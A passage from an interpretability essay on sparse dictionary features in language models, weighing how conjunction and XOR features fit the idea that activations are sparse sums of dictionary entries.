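In the medium-sized dictionary, many of these inputs instead activated entries that merged "a" with one of the longer prefixes. The largest dictionary had separate entries for "a" and for each prefix. The dip disappeared when smaller dictionaries could use as many entries at a time as the largest ones, so the merging resulted at least partly from too strict a limit on that number. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments.

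These results count against the idea that dictionaries just learn more combinations as they grow, but they don't show that the persistent features are logically simple. The largest dictionary for one of the models had a chain of entries from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane", and at the level of words, "John Coltrane" is as much a conjunction as "Michael Jordan". An atom in this theory is an efficient unit of description, which may or may not be logically basic. The theory also hasn't been tested on the residual stream of a text-generating model, where Marks found his XORs.

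### What remains of the additive picture

If a dictionary can contain conjunctions, any set of activations can be written as a sum of its entries. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for each of the 2^n combinations of n features, and each text uses exactly one entry. The claim that activations are sums of dictionary entries would then be true of every possible model and would predict nothing. It is informative only if the dictionary has far fewer than 2^n entries and each text uses few of them.

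In practice, then, a conjunction should get a dictionary entry only if the entry improves the description of ordinary text enough to justify including it. Suppose two independent features each occur in 1% of texts, and their interaction term is a tenth as long as either feature's vector. An entry for one of the features reduces the average squared error about 2,500 times as much as an entry for their AND, because the AND occurs a hundredth as often and its vector has about a twenty-fifth of the squared length. A dictionary of realistic size should therefore omit the AND, even if a probe trained on balanced data can read the XOR perfectly.

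The conjunction "Michael Jordan" easily qualifies as a feature, because the two names often occur together and the combination changes what the model should predict. A conjunction can also qualify if the model uses it, which takes causal tests to establish. By either standard, the number of features depends on how many combinations matter in text, and nothing suggests that this number grows like 2^n.

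Even when a list of features is manageable, the combinations it omits can still cause problems. Dictionaries minimise error on ordinary text, where a faint interaction between rare features hardly matters. The same features may be common or constant in a probe's training data, so the probe can reduce its error by relying on an XOR that no dictionary would include.
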